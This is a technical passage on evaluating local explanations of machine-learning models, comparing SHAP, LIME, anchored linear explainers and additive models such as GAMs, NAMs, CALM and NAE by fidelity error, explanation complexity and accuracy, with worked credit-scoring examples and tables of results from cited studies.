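SHAP usually scores badly on explanation complexity. Under the marginal value function, a feature that the model ignores gets exactly zero, because learning it never changes $v(S)$. Almost every other feature gets a nonzero share. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution is

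$$\phi_i(x) = w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. It is zero only if the weight is zero or the applicant's value exactly equals the average. If the average income is $40,000, an applicant who earns $40,001 gets a tiny contribution for income, and it counts as one component.

In a model with interactions, a feature's effects can cancel when SHAP averages them over the orders in which features are added, but they rarely cancel exactly. The number of features with nonzero SHAP values is therefore usually close to the number the model uses. Sampling noise in KernelSHAP can raise this count by giving small contributions to features that the model ignores.

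*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* warns that KernelSHAP's default regularisation selects features with AIC, a criterion that penalises extra terms, and that it can return exact zeros and break additivity. The study therefore turned the regularisation off.

The current documentation supports only part of that warning. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, the default setting has selected ten features. If a model has more than ten, the rest get attributions of exactly zero. AIC is still available, but users have to select it.

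Each row of contributions should still add up to the model's output minus the base value. The documentation states this without making an exception for the default. It describes the procedure as a "debiased lasso", which chooses features with a penalised regression and then re-estimates their contributions without the penalty. Users who rely on the sum can compute the residuals with both the default and `l1_reg=0`, which turns the selection off.

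A model with 300 features can therefore have a fidelity error of zero and an explanation complexity of at most ten, even if all 300 matter. Selecting features before the final regression moves the error caused by a short list from the total into the individual contributions. If the explanation of the applicant's score can use only debt and credit history, their contributions have to add up to −55, although their Shapley values add up to −75. The total is exact, but the two contributions are off by a combined 20 points, the same as the gap from cutting the list afterwards.

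A count of exactly ten for nearly every input is a strong sign that the count reflects the regularisation setting rather than the model. Papers that report SHAP's explanation complexity should state the regularisation they used.

### Different backgrounds, same total

The choice of background can change every contribution without affecting the fidelity error. Suppose the lender's model is a GAM, and three analysts explain the applicant's score of 585 with different backgrounds:

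| Background | Base value | Income | Debt | Credit history | Total | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 640 | +20 | −45 | −30 | 585 | 3 |
| Approved applicants | 690 | −10 | −60 | −35 | 585 | 3 |
| One applicant with the same income | 660 | 0 | −45 | −30 | 585 | 2 |

Her income raises her score compared with all applicants but lowers it compared with approved ones. If she is compared with a single reference applicant, any feature on which the two match gets a value of zero, so this choice can also reduce the number of nonzero features. All three explanations are exact, but each compares her score with a different baseline.

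The choice between marginal and conditional averages also matters when features are related. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two features that measure the same thing in different units, so that $x_1 = 2x_2$. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ then give identical outputs on all real data. For the input (2, 1), where both output 21, marginal averages with a base value of zero give contributions of 20 and 1 for the first model, but 2 and 19 for the second. Conditional averages give 10.5 to each feature in both models, and the contributions again sum to 21.

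Zhao and colleagues prefer the conditional version because they want explanations to show what information the features carry, but it is hard to estimate. In another of their examples, the model is $10x_2$ and the first feature is irrelevant. Only one row in the data has $x_1 = 5$, and its output is 10. An estimate based on that single row gives each feature a contribution of 5. The sum is again correct, but the contributions should be 0 and 10.

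For a lender that has to report the factors its model scored, marginal averages seem the better choice because they can't give credit to a feature the model ignores. But they run the model on unrealistic combinations of feature values, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. At a minimum, a SHAP explanation should come with its value function and background set.

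### The UCI Adult study

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* shows how much an explanation can change while its sum stays exact. The study trained a random forest of 200 trees on UCI Adult, a 1994 US census extract, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Then, without retraining the forest, it replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range. The six versions used 3, 5 or 10 ranges, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people.

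The study used KernelSHAP to explain the forest's predictions for the same 120 people with each version and with their original ages. Including two side tests and three runs of everything, this produced 3,240 explanations, each using 1,500 of the 4,096 possible sets and 40 background rows. The study also measured how much age's contribution differed between runs on the original ages with different random seeds, and called a change "large" if it exceeded 95% of those differences.

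The largest residual in all 3,240 explanations was $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error. The predictions barely changed either, but age's contribution often did:

| Age ranges | Predicted class changed | Median change in probability | Median change in age's contribution | Large change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 0.0052 | 0.0215 | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 73% |
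| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 0.0005 | 0.0012 | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 1.7% | 0.0034 | 0.0062 | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 3.3% | 0.0014 | 0.0036 | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.8% | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 45% |

The last column shows that 45–94% of people had a large change in age's contribution but the same predicted class. However, "large" here means large compared with the noise, which was very small. With ten age ranges containing equal numbers of people, the median change was less than a tenth of a percentage point, which few readers would care about. Only the coarsest version changed age's contribution by about two percentage points. The order of the features hardly changed, and the three most important were typically the same in every version.

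To see why the residuals could not reveal the changes, let $q$ be the function that replaces an age with its midpoint. KernelSHAP builds its test inputs by combining values from $x$ with values from background rows. Since $q$ affects only age, applying it before or after the combining gives the same result. With $B$ as the background set, this means that

$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \text{KernelSHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B)).$$

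The left side of the equality explains the forest with the age ranges built in, while the right side explains the original forest for a person with a different age, against a background with different ages. The study confirmed the equality numerically for 12 people. Both explanations are therefore exact, but for different inputs.

Each one satisfies its own sum constraint. Subtracting one constraint from the other gives

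$$f(q(x)) - f(x) = \Delta\phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{12} \Delta\phi_i,$$

where $\Delta$ marks the change in each term. This is one equation for 12 contributions. If the prediction and the base value stay the same, age can lose two percentage points and occupation can gain two, and the residual is still zero.

Comparing the new explanation's total with the forest's original output wouldn't have helped much. The difference between them equals the change in the prediction, and in the coarsest version the median difference was only about a quarter of the median change in age's contribution.

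The changes aren't necessarily errors, since a different contribution for age may be correct when the forest treats a 45-year-old as 67. The study can't separate this from any effect of the explanation method, and it covers only one feature, one dataset and one type of model. But *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* had already shown that changing age ranges can alter SHAP's results for a fixed model, and warned that people could use this to make a discriminatory model look neutral.

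The study also computed 5,400 LIME explanations, with five runs instead of three. LIME's coefficient for age changed by more than its typical difference between runs in only two of the six versions, both with three ranges. In the coarsest version, 55% of people had a large change but kept the same predicted class, while nobody did in the other five versions.

This is weak evidence that LIME is more stable. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's, so a change had to be bigger to stand out. LIME's intercept can also absorb a change in the model's output, whereas with SHAP the change has to appear in the base value or the contributions. The study couldn't determine how much each of these mattered.

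LIME's usual quality score, the local $R^2$, revealed the change no better than SHAP's residual did. Its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every version, including the coarsest, where the age coefficient clearly changed. The median rose to about 0.62 with LIME's default setting turned on, which sorts numerical features into LIME's own ranges before fitting the linear model.

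## Scoring LIME explanations

LIME's scores are nearly the reverse of SHAP's. LIME's fidelity error is rarely zero, because no step of the algorithm makes the contributions add up to the model's output. Its explanation complexity is usually the number the user requested.

### From altered copies to a sum

LIME first translates the input into an interpretable representation, a list of ones and zeros that people can understand even if the model uses a different representation. For an email, each entry records whether a word is present. For a photograph, it records whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. For a table of numbers, LIME by default divides each feature into four ranges with equal numbers of people, and each entry records whether a copy's value falls in the same range as the applicant's. A component is then a statement about a range, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular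 LIME* (2020) gives the example "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8".

The rest of the algorithm has five steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the input. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues keep a random number of randomly chosen words. For tables, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, describe, LIME picks one of the four ranges at random for each feature and draws a value from it.
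2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy $z$ the weight $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\nu^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from $x$ and $\nu$ is the kernel width.
4. Choose $k$ entries with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero.
5. Estimate the weights of those $k$ entries again by weighted least squares, without the penalty.

The result is an intercept $b$ and $k$ coefficients $w_i$. At $x$ itself every entry is 1, so the explanation's total is

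$$T(x) = b + \sum_i w_i.$$

Suppose LIME explains the score of 585 with an intercept of 648, −41 for debt in the highest range and −25 for a credit history in the shortest range. The total is 582, so the gap is 3 points and the count is 2. If the user turns off the ranges so that LIME uses raw numbers, each component is the coefficient times the applicant's value, not the coefficient alone.

KernelSHAP is also a weighted regression, but it gives the full set of features infinite weight, which forces an exact fit at $x$. LIME's formula gives $x$ a weight of $\exp(0) = 1$, the highest any copy can have, but thousands of other copies can together have more influence on the fit. If the model curves near $x$, the best-fitting line will usually pass above or below $f(x)$.

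Adding the gap to the intercept after fitting brings the fidelity error to zero but leaves the coefficients unchanged, so the zero gives no new information about them. This adjustment also raises the weighted mean squared neighbourhood error by exactly the square of the gap, because the residuals of a least-squares fit with an intercept average zero. In the example, the increase is 9 squared points.

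Published scores for LIME often leave out the gap at $x$. For example, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) defines fidelity only over altered copies. In *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models*, Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022) measure agreement at $x$ with "local concordance" and agreement around it with "local fidelity". They warn that an explanation with low concordance does not explain what happens in the example itself. Their concordance is one minus the ratio of the gap to the largest possible gap. In *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) used an earlier version, which is one minus the gap, with a minimum of zero. If no gap exceeds 1, an average concordance of 0.95 on that earlier version means a fidelity error of 0.05.

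### The budget decides the count

With a budget of $k$, LIME normally returns $k$ terms, however many features the model uses. All 160 LIME explanations that Koriche and colleagues computed with a budget of five had five terms. Ribeiro and colleagues set the budget to ten in their simulations and to six in an experiment with people, and left the choice of other values to future work.

The user sets the budget $k$ on the number of components in a LIME explanation, so a reported explanation complexity of 5 is a setting. Removing the budget doesn't help much, since sampling noise gives small nonzero coefficients even to features that the model ignores. It is more informative to fix an error tolerance, raise $k$ until LIME meets it, and report that $k$. If one applicant's score then needs three components and another's needs twelve, the difference reflects the model and the method.

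LIME's intercept also creates a loophole, because LIME fits a new one for each input. If the model's output is 585 for one applicant and 700 for the next, LIME could use those numbers as the intercepts and include no components. The explanations would score zero on both measures without explaining anything. SHAP's base value is the same for every applicant, so explanations with no components can match every output only if the model is constant. Reporting the neighbourhood error as well closes the loophole for LIME.

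### Ranges, kernel width and sample size

The default ranges cause a gap at $x$ even when the model is linear. Suppose a model's score rises by one point for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant who earns $58,000 falls in the range from $40,000 to $60,000. LIME uses only whether each copy is inside that range, so its total at $x$ is the average score for copies inside it. If their average income is $50,000, the total is 8 points too low.

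Garreau and von Luxburg derived the general formula for linear models, assuming normally distributed copies and no penalty on the weights. It amounts to

$$T(x) \approx f(m),$$

where $m$ is the weighted average of the copies' values within the applicant's ranges, feature by feature. LIME's total is the model's output at the centre of the applicant's box, and the gap is zero only if she is at the centre or the differences happen to cancel.

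Narrower ranges bring the centre closer to her but can make the fit around her worse. Take a score equal to a single feature that is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and give all copies equal weight. Averaged over applicants, the results are:

| Number of ranges | Fidelity error | Root-mean-square neighbourhood error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 27.2 |

With ten ranges, LIME describes a tenth of the copies well and uses a single number for the other nine tenths. An evaluator would choose ten ranges based only on the gap at $x$, but two based only on the neighbourhood.

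A smaller kernel width gives more weight to copies close to the applicant, which moves $m$ towards her and shrinks the gap. But if the width is very small, only copies inside all of her ranges have noticeable weight. Those copies give the linear model identical inputs, so Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that the fit becomes a constant and misses everything relevant. Both errors could then be close to zero if the evaluator tested on the same tiny neighbourhood, so a fair comparison of kernel widths requires one fixed test neighbourhood.

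Some widths also give an important feature a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg explained the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, which doesn't depend on the eight other features. At a width of 1, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both features. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero, which made the explanation shorter even though the model was the same. A coefficient is zero when the feature's weighted average inside the range equals its weighted average outside.

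There is no accepted rule for choosing the kernel width. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that researchers still debate the choice and that the width should be small when the model is highly non-linear.

Adding copies reduces only the noise. In Garreau and von Luxburg's bound, the random error in the coefficients shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many copies halve it. As copies are added, the total approaches $f(m)$ rather than $f(x)$. When they repeated the explanation of the same linear model 100 times with 10,000 copies each, the gaps clustered around a value well away from zero. More copies will help if LIME's gap changes a lot between random seeds. If the gap stays the same, the cause is the ranges, the width, the budget or the linear form.

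### What a linear surrogate costs

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists both poor sampling and an overly simple surrogate as causes of low fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the second cause from the start, noting that a model that is highly non-linear even close to $x$ may have no faithful linear explanation. The interpretable representation can also be too weak. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, whose predictions can't be explained by the presence or absence of image patches.

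In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) measured how much a non-linear surrogate helps. Their method, HF-LIME, replaces the linear model with MARS, which adds up "hinge" functions, such as $\max(0, \text{debt} - 5)$, and their products. A hinge is flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other, so a sum of hinges can bend. HF-LIME also draws its copies from a ball around $x$, whereas LIME draws them from the whole feature space and uses weights to make the fit local.

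Tests compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same ball as HF-LIME but fits a linear model. They covered five datasets, three types of classifier and six kernel widths, with 50,000 new samples around each input. HF-LIME's root-mean-square neighbourhood error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON's was 47.0% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement came from the sampling. The 32% difference between HF-LIME and LEMON is the better estimate of how much error a linear model adds.

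That cost depends heavily on the model. On the credit data, at a kernel width of 0.5, the errors in predicted probability were:

| Explained model | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.381 | 0.277 | 0.118 |
| Random forest | 0.205 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| Neural network | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.140 |

Allowing bends roughly halved the error for the first two models but reduced it by only 8% for the neural network. In a few cases the bends increased the error. For a neural network trained on the breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, LEMON had an error of 0.228 and HF-LIME 0.287.

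These figures don't measure the gap at $x$. The paper also doesn't report how many terms each explanation used. A feature that needs one term in a linear model may need two or three hinges, so some of the lower error may come from longer explanations.

HF-LIME's contributions also need a correction before they are summed. The surrogate is $\beta_0 + \sum_q \beta_q h_q(z)$, where $h_q$ is a hinge or a product of hinges. The paper defines each term's contribution as $\beta_q$ alone, but the correct contribution for an input $x$ is $\beta_q h_q(x)$. For example, the term $-4\max(0, \text{debt} - 5)$, with debt in thousands of dollars, lowers the total by 12 when debt is 8 and has no effect when debt is 3, yet the paper's formula gives −4 in both cases.

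### Anchoring and relevance error

An explainer can keep the surrogate linear and require it to equal $f(x)$ at $x$, rather than allow a more flexible surrogate. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2025) proposed sparse linear explanations for models that output a number. Their 2026 paper, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, also covers classifiers and combines this anchoring with a limit of $k$ terms.

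The paper's features all equal +1 or −1, and an altered copy keeps each one's value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. Here a larger $\sigma$ means a tighter neighbourhood, the opposite of a larger kernel width in LIME. The loss is

$$\ell(y, y') = \tfrac14 (y-y')^2,$$

which for two classes labelled −1 and +1 is 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they differ. What the paper calls fidelity error is the average of $\ell(w \cdot z, f(z))$ over the copies, a squared neighbourhood error.

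The team's real target is another quantity, the relevance error:

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,\ell(f(z), f(x)) \;\big|\; w \cdot z = w \cdot x\,\big].$$

The relevance error measures how far the model's outputs are from $f(x)$ on only the copies that have the same total as $x$. Suppose a lender approves an applicant, and the explanation uses only her income of at least $65,000 and her debt of at most 30% of income. If the lender would reject 2% of applicants who share those two facts but vary in other ways, the relevance error is 0.02. A low value means that the listed features nearly determine the output.

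Minimising relevance error directly is extremely hard because an algorithm has to search through the possible sets of features and, for each set, average over a number of copies that grows exponentially with the number of features. The team proves that the problem is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so an efficient exact algorithm is very unlikely. They therefore minimise the neighbourhood error $F$ and use it to bound the relevance error.

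The proof is short. Let $A$ be the set of copies with the same total as $x$. Since losses are never negative, the average loss over all copies is at least the probability of $A$ times the average loss within $A$. For an anchored explanation, every copy in $A$ has a total of exactly $f(x)$, so the average loss within $A$ is the relevance error. This gives $R \le F/\Pr(A)$. A copy is certain to be in $A$ if all of the features used in the explanation keep their values, which has a probability of at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$. Therefore

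$$R(w) \;\le\; (1+e^{-\sigma})^k\, F(w).$$

For $k = 5$, the factor is 32 at $\sigma = 0$, about 4.8 at $\sigma = 1$ and 1.9 at $\sigma = 2$. The bound holds in only one direction, because an explanation with a low relevance error can still be badly wrong for copies outside $A$.

The two-feature model $3x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ shows why the proof needs anchoring. At (1, 1) its output is 5. With $\sigma = 0$ and one term, the factor is 2:

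| Explanation | Total at (1, 1) | $F$ | $2F$ | Relevance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5x_1$ (anchored) | 5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| $3x_1$ (not anchored) | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The unanchored explanation has a third of the neighbourhood error, but its relevance error is twice what the bound would allow.

Both explanations have the same relevance error because both use only $x_1$. The copies with the same total are those with $x_1 = 1$, whatever the weight. The paper notes that this holds in general unless some weights can cancel each other. Relevance error therefore mostly measures the choice of features. It can't distinguish a contribution of 3 from one of 5, or even a correct sign from a wrong one.

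### Two solvers and 16 benchmarks

Koriche and colleagues propose two ways to find an anchored explanation. One is an exact solver that uses mixed-integer programming. It gives each feature an on-off switch, allows at most $k$ to be on, and searches for the switch settings and weights with the lowest squared error on a sample of copies. If it finishes in time, its answer is provably the best possible for that sample.

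The iterative solver starts with the whole prediction in the intercept. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and after each adjustment moves to the nearest explanation that has at most $k$ terms and still adds up to $f(x)$. At $k = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the theory guarantees only that its error is within a factor of about 516 of the optimum, plus a small tolerance. In the experiments, the two solvers' errors matched to three decimals on 12 of the 16 datasets, and the iterative solver was never more than 6% worse. It took at most 0.14 seconds per explanation, while the exact solver often hit its two-minute limit.

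The experiments covered eight classification and eight regression datasets with 12 to 1,652 binary features. For each dataset, the team trained a neural network and explained its output for ten inputs, using five terms, 5,000 copies and $\sigma = 1$. All outputs ranged from −1 to 1.

LIME's fidelity error, its average gap at $x$, ranged from 0.026 on medical charges to 0.783 on Nomao, a classification dataset. The gap was above 1 in 7 of the 80 classification tasks. The two classes are 2 apart, so the paper is wrong to describe a gap above 1 as more than the distance between them. Such a gap is still serious because it normally puts the total on the wrong class's side of zero.

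On fresh copies, LIME nevertheless had a lower neighbourhood error than the exact solver on 14 of the 16 datasets. The relevance errors point the other way:

| Dataset | $F$, exact solver | $F$, LIME | Relevance error, exact solver | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult (income) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
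| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Medical charges | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| California housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

The team has a good argument that LIME's lower neighbourhood error comes from not matching $f(x)$ at $x$. When the exact solver finishes, no anchored explanation with five terms and weights between −1 and 1 has a lower error on the same sample than the one it returns. LIME also used five terms and weights within those limits, so it could have a lower error only because it was not anchored. The measurements fit this argument, since LIME's relative advantage across tasks had a correlation of 0.92 with its gap from $f(x)$ at $x$, and in 56 of the 160 tasks it had no advantage, despite having more explanations to choose from.

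Correcting LIME's intercept after fitting would be a poor substitute for the solvers. On Nomao, it would raise the neighbourhood error from 0.190 to roughly 0.34, if LIME's residuals average zero in the neighbourhood. The exact solver's error was only 0.227 because it selected its features and weights under the constraint.

LIME's relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on medical charges, with a median ratio of 1.3. Ten inputs per dataset is a small sample, and most of the differences are smaller than the spread between inputs. But if the methods were equally good, the chance of LIME having the higher error on all 15 datasets without a tie would be about 1 in 33,000.

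The result also held when the team changed the settings on four of the datasets. LIME had the higher relevance error at every budget from one to eight terms and at every $\sigma$ from 0 to 1.75. The anchored methods did better with 100 copies than LIME did with 100,000.

The paper attributes LIME's higher relevance error to the missing anchor, which can only be an indirect cause. Relevance error depends mostly on which features an explanation uses, so LIME must have picked less decisive ones. The intercept may be part of the reason, because it takes up one of the five terms without narrowing down the copies.

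Koriche and colleagues designed the winning methods and also chose the criterion, relevance error, which LIME's designers never aimed to minimise. The comparison is still reasonably fair, because the two solvers don't minimise relevance error directly either. LIME's lower neighbourhood error is a reason to prefer it for predicting how the score would respond to changes in many features. The anchored explanation seems clearly better for a lender's letter that lists five reasons and a total, where LIME's gaps at $x$ are a problem whichever criterion one prefers.

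The experiments also included MAPLE, which Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) introduced in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*. MAPLE trains a random forest on the model's outputs, weights each copy by the share of trees that put it in the same leaf as $x$, and fits a linear model with those weights. Plumb and colleagues reported that MAPLE's local explanations were more faithful than LIME's on several datasets.

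In the 2026 experiments, MAPLE had a lower neighbourhood error than LIME on only the six datasets with the most features, where the lack of a budget lets MAPLE use the most terms. On the largest of these, the standard deviation of the number of terms was 649, more than the average, so a user couldn't know in advance how long an explanation would be. MAPLE's explanations also failed to match $f(x)$ in 84% of the tasks.

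MAPLE always matched $f(x)$ on only one dataset, Medical charges, and it did so through the intercept loophole, by returning a constant with no contribution from any feature. This gave it zero fidelity error and the shortest possible explanation, but its neighbourhood error was 0.013, compared with 0.001 for LIME and both anchored solvers.

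## Scoring models that are built as sums

A generalised additive model (GAM) doesn't need SHAP or LIME, because its own terms can serve as the explanation. With its output scale written out, it has the form

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\big) = \eta(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i),$$

where $g$, the link function, sets the scale on which the model adds. If the model predicts points, $g$ changes nothing. If it predicts a probability, $g$ usually converts the probability to log-odds. Taking $\phi_0 = \beta_0$ and $\phi_i(x) = f_i(x_i)$, the residual on the additive scale is

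$$\eta(x) - \beta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i) = 0$$

for every input, because the explanation and the model are the same formula. Zero fidelity error is therefore no evidence that a GAM is a good model.

A GAM has at most one nonzero component per feature, and it usually has that many, partly because of a convention. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from $\beta_0$ leaves every output unchanged, so modellers usually shift each curve to average zero over the data. Suppose the lender's model takes off 20 points for a missed payment, and 10% of applicants have missed one. Before the shift, this component is zero for the other 90%. The shift changes it to −18 for people who missed a payment and +2 for everyone else, which raises the average count by 0.9 without changing the model's outputs.

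### Curves, pairs and varying coefficients

A neural additive model (NAM) trains a separate small neural network for each feature:

$$\eta(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{NN}_i(x_i).$$

In the experiments of *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), each network had hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, or about 11,300 parameters per feature. Only the network's output, a single number, counts as a component. Since the network has only one input, a single curve shows everything it does. A NAM therefore has the same component count as a GAM made of straight lines.

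The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve from many small decision trees, which gives a step function. Boosted models can also include pairwise terms, and the general name for additive models with such terms is GA²M:

$$\eta(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(j,k) \in P} h_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

Here $P$ is the list of pairs that the model uses, and $h_{jk}$ is the joint effect of one pair. Each pair counts as one component, so the model has up to $n + |P|$ components. On a dataset of hourly bike rentals with 11 features, the boosted GA²M in the same experiments had 10 pairs, and so 21 components in total. Seven of the pairs involved the hour of the day.

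Anyone who wants one number per feature has to divide the pairwise terms, and the model doesn't determine how. In the two-feature model $3x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, the interaction term $x_1x_2$ can be assigned to $x_1$, assigned to $x_2$, or split equally between them. At (1, 1), the contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 4 and 1, 3 and 2, or 3.5 and 1.5, respectively. All three pairs add up to 5, but only the last consists of Shapley values.

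A self-explaining network looks like a linear model, but a neural network chooses new coefficients for every input:

$$f(x) = a + \sum_{i} \pi_i(x)\, z_i.$$

The $z_i$ are features or concepts, and each product $\pi_i(x)z_i$ is a component, so there are at most as many components as features or concepts. The fidelity error is again zero by identity. This form restricts the model much less than a GAM does, because each coefficient can depend on the whole input. If $z_1$ is never zero, any model fits this form with the single component $(f(x)/z_1)\,z_1$.

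An early version for images used concepts the network had learned. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that people label learned concepts inconsistently. They add that ordinary fixed coefficients would be enough if the concepts were unambiguous.

### Accuracy, the missing third measure

Neither measure compares the model's predictions with real outcomes. This matters more for models built as sums, because requiring a model to be a sum can change its predictions, while SHAP and LIME explain a model without changing its predictions.

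Suppose the outcomes that the lender wants to predict equal $3x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ exactly. The sum $3x_1 + x_2$ has a fidelity error of 1 when it explains a model that has learned this function. If the lender uses $3x_1 + x_2$ as the model, the fidelity error is zero, and the gap of 1 becomes an error in the predictions:

| Model in use | Explanation | Fidelity error | Complexity | Average prediction error |
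|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full function | $3x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Full function | Shapley values | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GA²M | Its own three terms | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GAM | Its own two terms | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The GAM scores the same as the Shapley values and better than the GA²M on fidelity error and complexity alone, although it is the only model here that makes wrong predictions.

The loss on real data varies a lot. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) compared additive, pairwise and black-box models on six datasets, three of which show the range. For house prices and song years, lower errors are better, and for income, a higher AUC is better. The last row is the neural additive expert (NAE), the paper's own design.

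| Model | Components for $n$ features | House prices (root-mean-square error) | Income (AUC) | Song year (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best black box | – | 0.443 | 0.928 | 76.21 |
| EBM | $n$ | 0.559 | 0.927 | 85.81 |
| NAM | $n$ | 0.572 | 0.910 | 85.25 |
| Boosted GA²M | up to $n(n+1)/2$ | 0.492 | 0.928 | 83.16 |
| NAE | $n$ | 0.451 | 0.927 | 78.66 |

The EBM's error on house prices is 26% higher than that of the best black box, but on income the EBM is almost as accurate. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports similarly mixed results. XGBoost, the black box in its experiments, beat the GAM on 12 of 14 regression datasets but on only 5 of 10 classification datasets. The lender should therefore train both kinds of model and compare their accuracy, because the additive model may be just as accurate.

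### Three designs from 2026

Several recent designs try to recover the lost accuracy while keeping one contribution per feature. In a conditionally additive local model (CALM), the subject of *Interpretability-by-Design*, a feature can have several curves, and conditions on the other features decide which one applies:

$$\eta(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{(r_i(x_{-i}))}(x_i).$$

$x_{-i}$ means all the features except $i$, and $r_i$ determines which curve applies to feature $i$. In the bike-rental model, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

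Training starts with a black box, which the algorithm uses only to find the interactions. For each feature with strong interactions, it grows a small decision tree that splits the data into regions where the feature's effect is more uniform. It keeps the trees that noticeably improve an additive imitation of the black box. Then it fits the curves to the real outcomes.

A CALM has no more components per prediction than a GAM, and it can have fewer. In the model $3x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, the last two terms cancel when $x_1 = -1$, so a CALM can give $x_2$ the curve $2x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and a flat zero when $x_1 = -1$. Its fidelity error is zero. It uses two components for half of the inputs and one for the other half, so its complexity is 1.5, compared with 2 for the Shapley values.

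This count leaves out the extra curves and the conditions that select them, which the reader also has to learn. With the default limit of two levels of splits, CALMs had about 8 more curves than a GAM on average, while the boosted GA²Ms had 14 or 15 pairwise surfaces, which are harder to read.

CALMs were at least as accurate as the GAMs on all 24 datasets, counting differences within the variation between test runs as ties. Where XGBoost beat the GAM, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. The boosted GA²M was more accurate than CALM on 11 datasets and less accurate on one. Adding a third level of splits to CALM raised the median share of the gap closed to 49% in regression and 41% in classification, but in regression it also doubled the typical number of interactions.

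In a small user study, 25 people answered questions about how the predicted rentals change with the hour. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with the GA²M's plots. The team didn't balance the order in which people saw the two kinds of plot, so practice may have affected the difference. One difficulty with CALM's curves is that the hour also determines which temperature curve applies. Moving from 6 to 7 am adds between 36 and 334 rentals that don't appear in the hour's own curve.

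The NAE gives each feature several small networks, called experts, and lets a gate weight them:

$$f(x) = \omega_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i(x), \qquad o_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{ik}(x)\, g_{ik}(x_i).$$

Each expert $g_{ik}$ depends on one feature, but the weights $r_{ik}$ depend on all the features. A penalty $\lambda$ pushes the experts for each feature toward the same function. If they are identical, the weights have no effect and the model is a GAM.

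Xiong and colleagues measured how far the model is from a GAM with an "additivity" score. For each feature, it takes the share of the contribution's variance that the feature's own value accounts for, then averages over the features. On house prices they found:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Additivity | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
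| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

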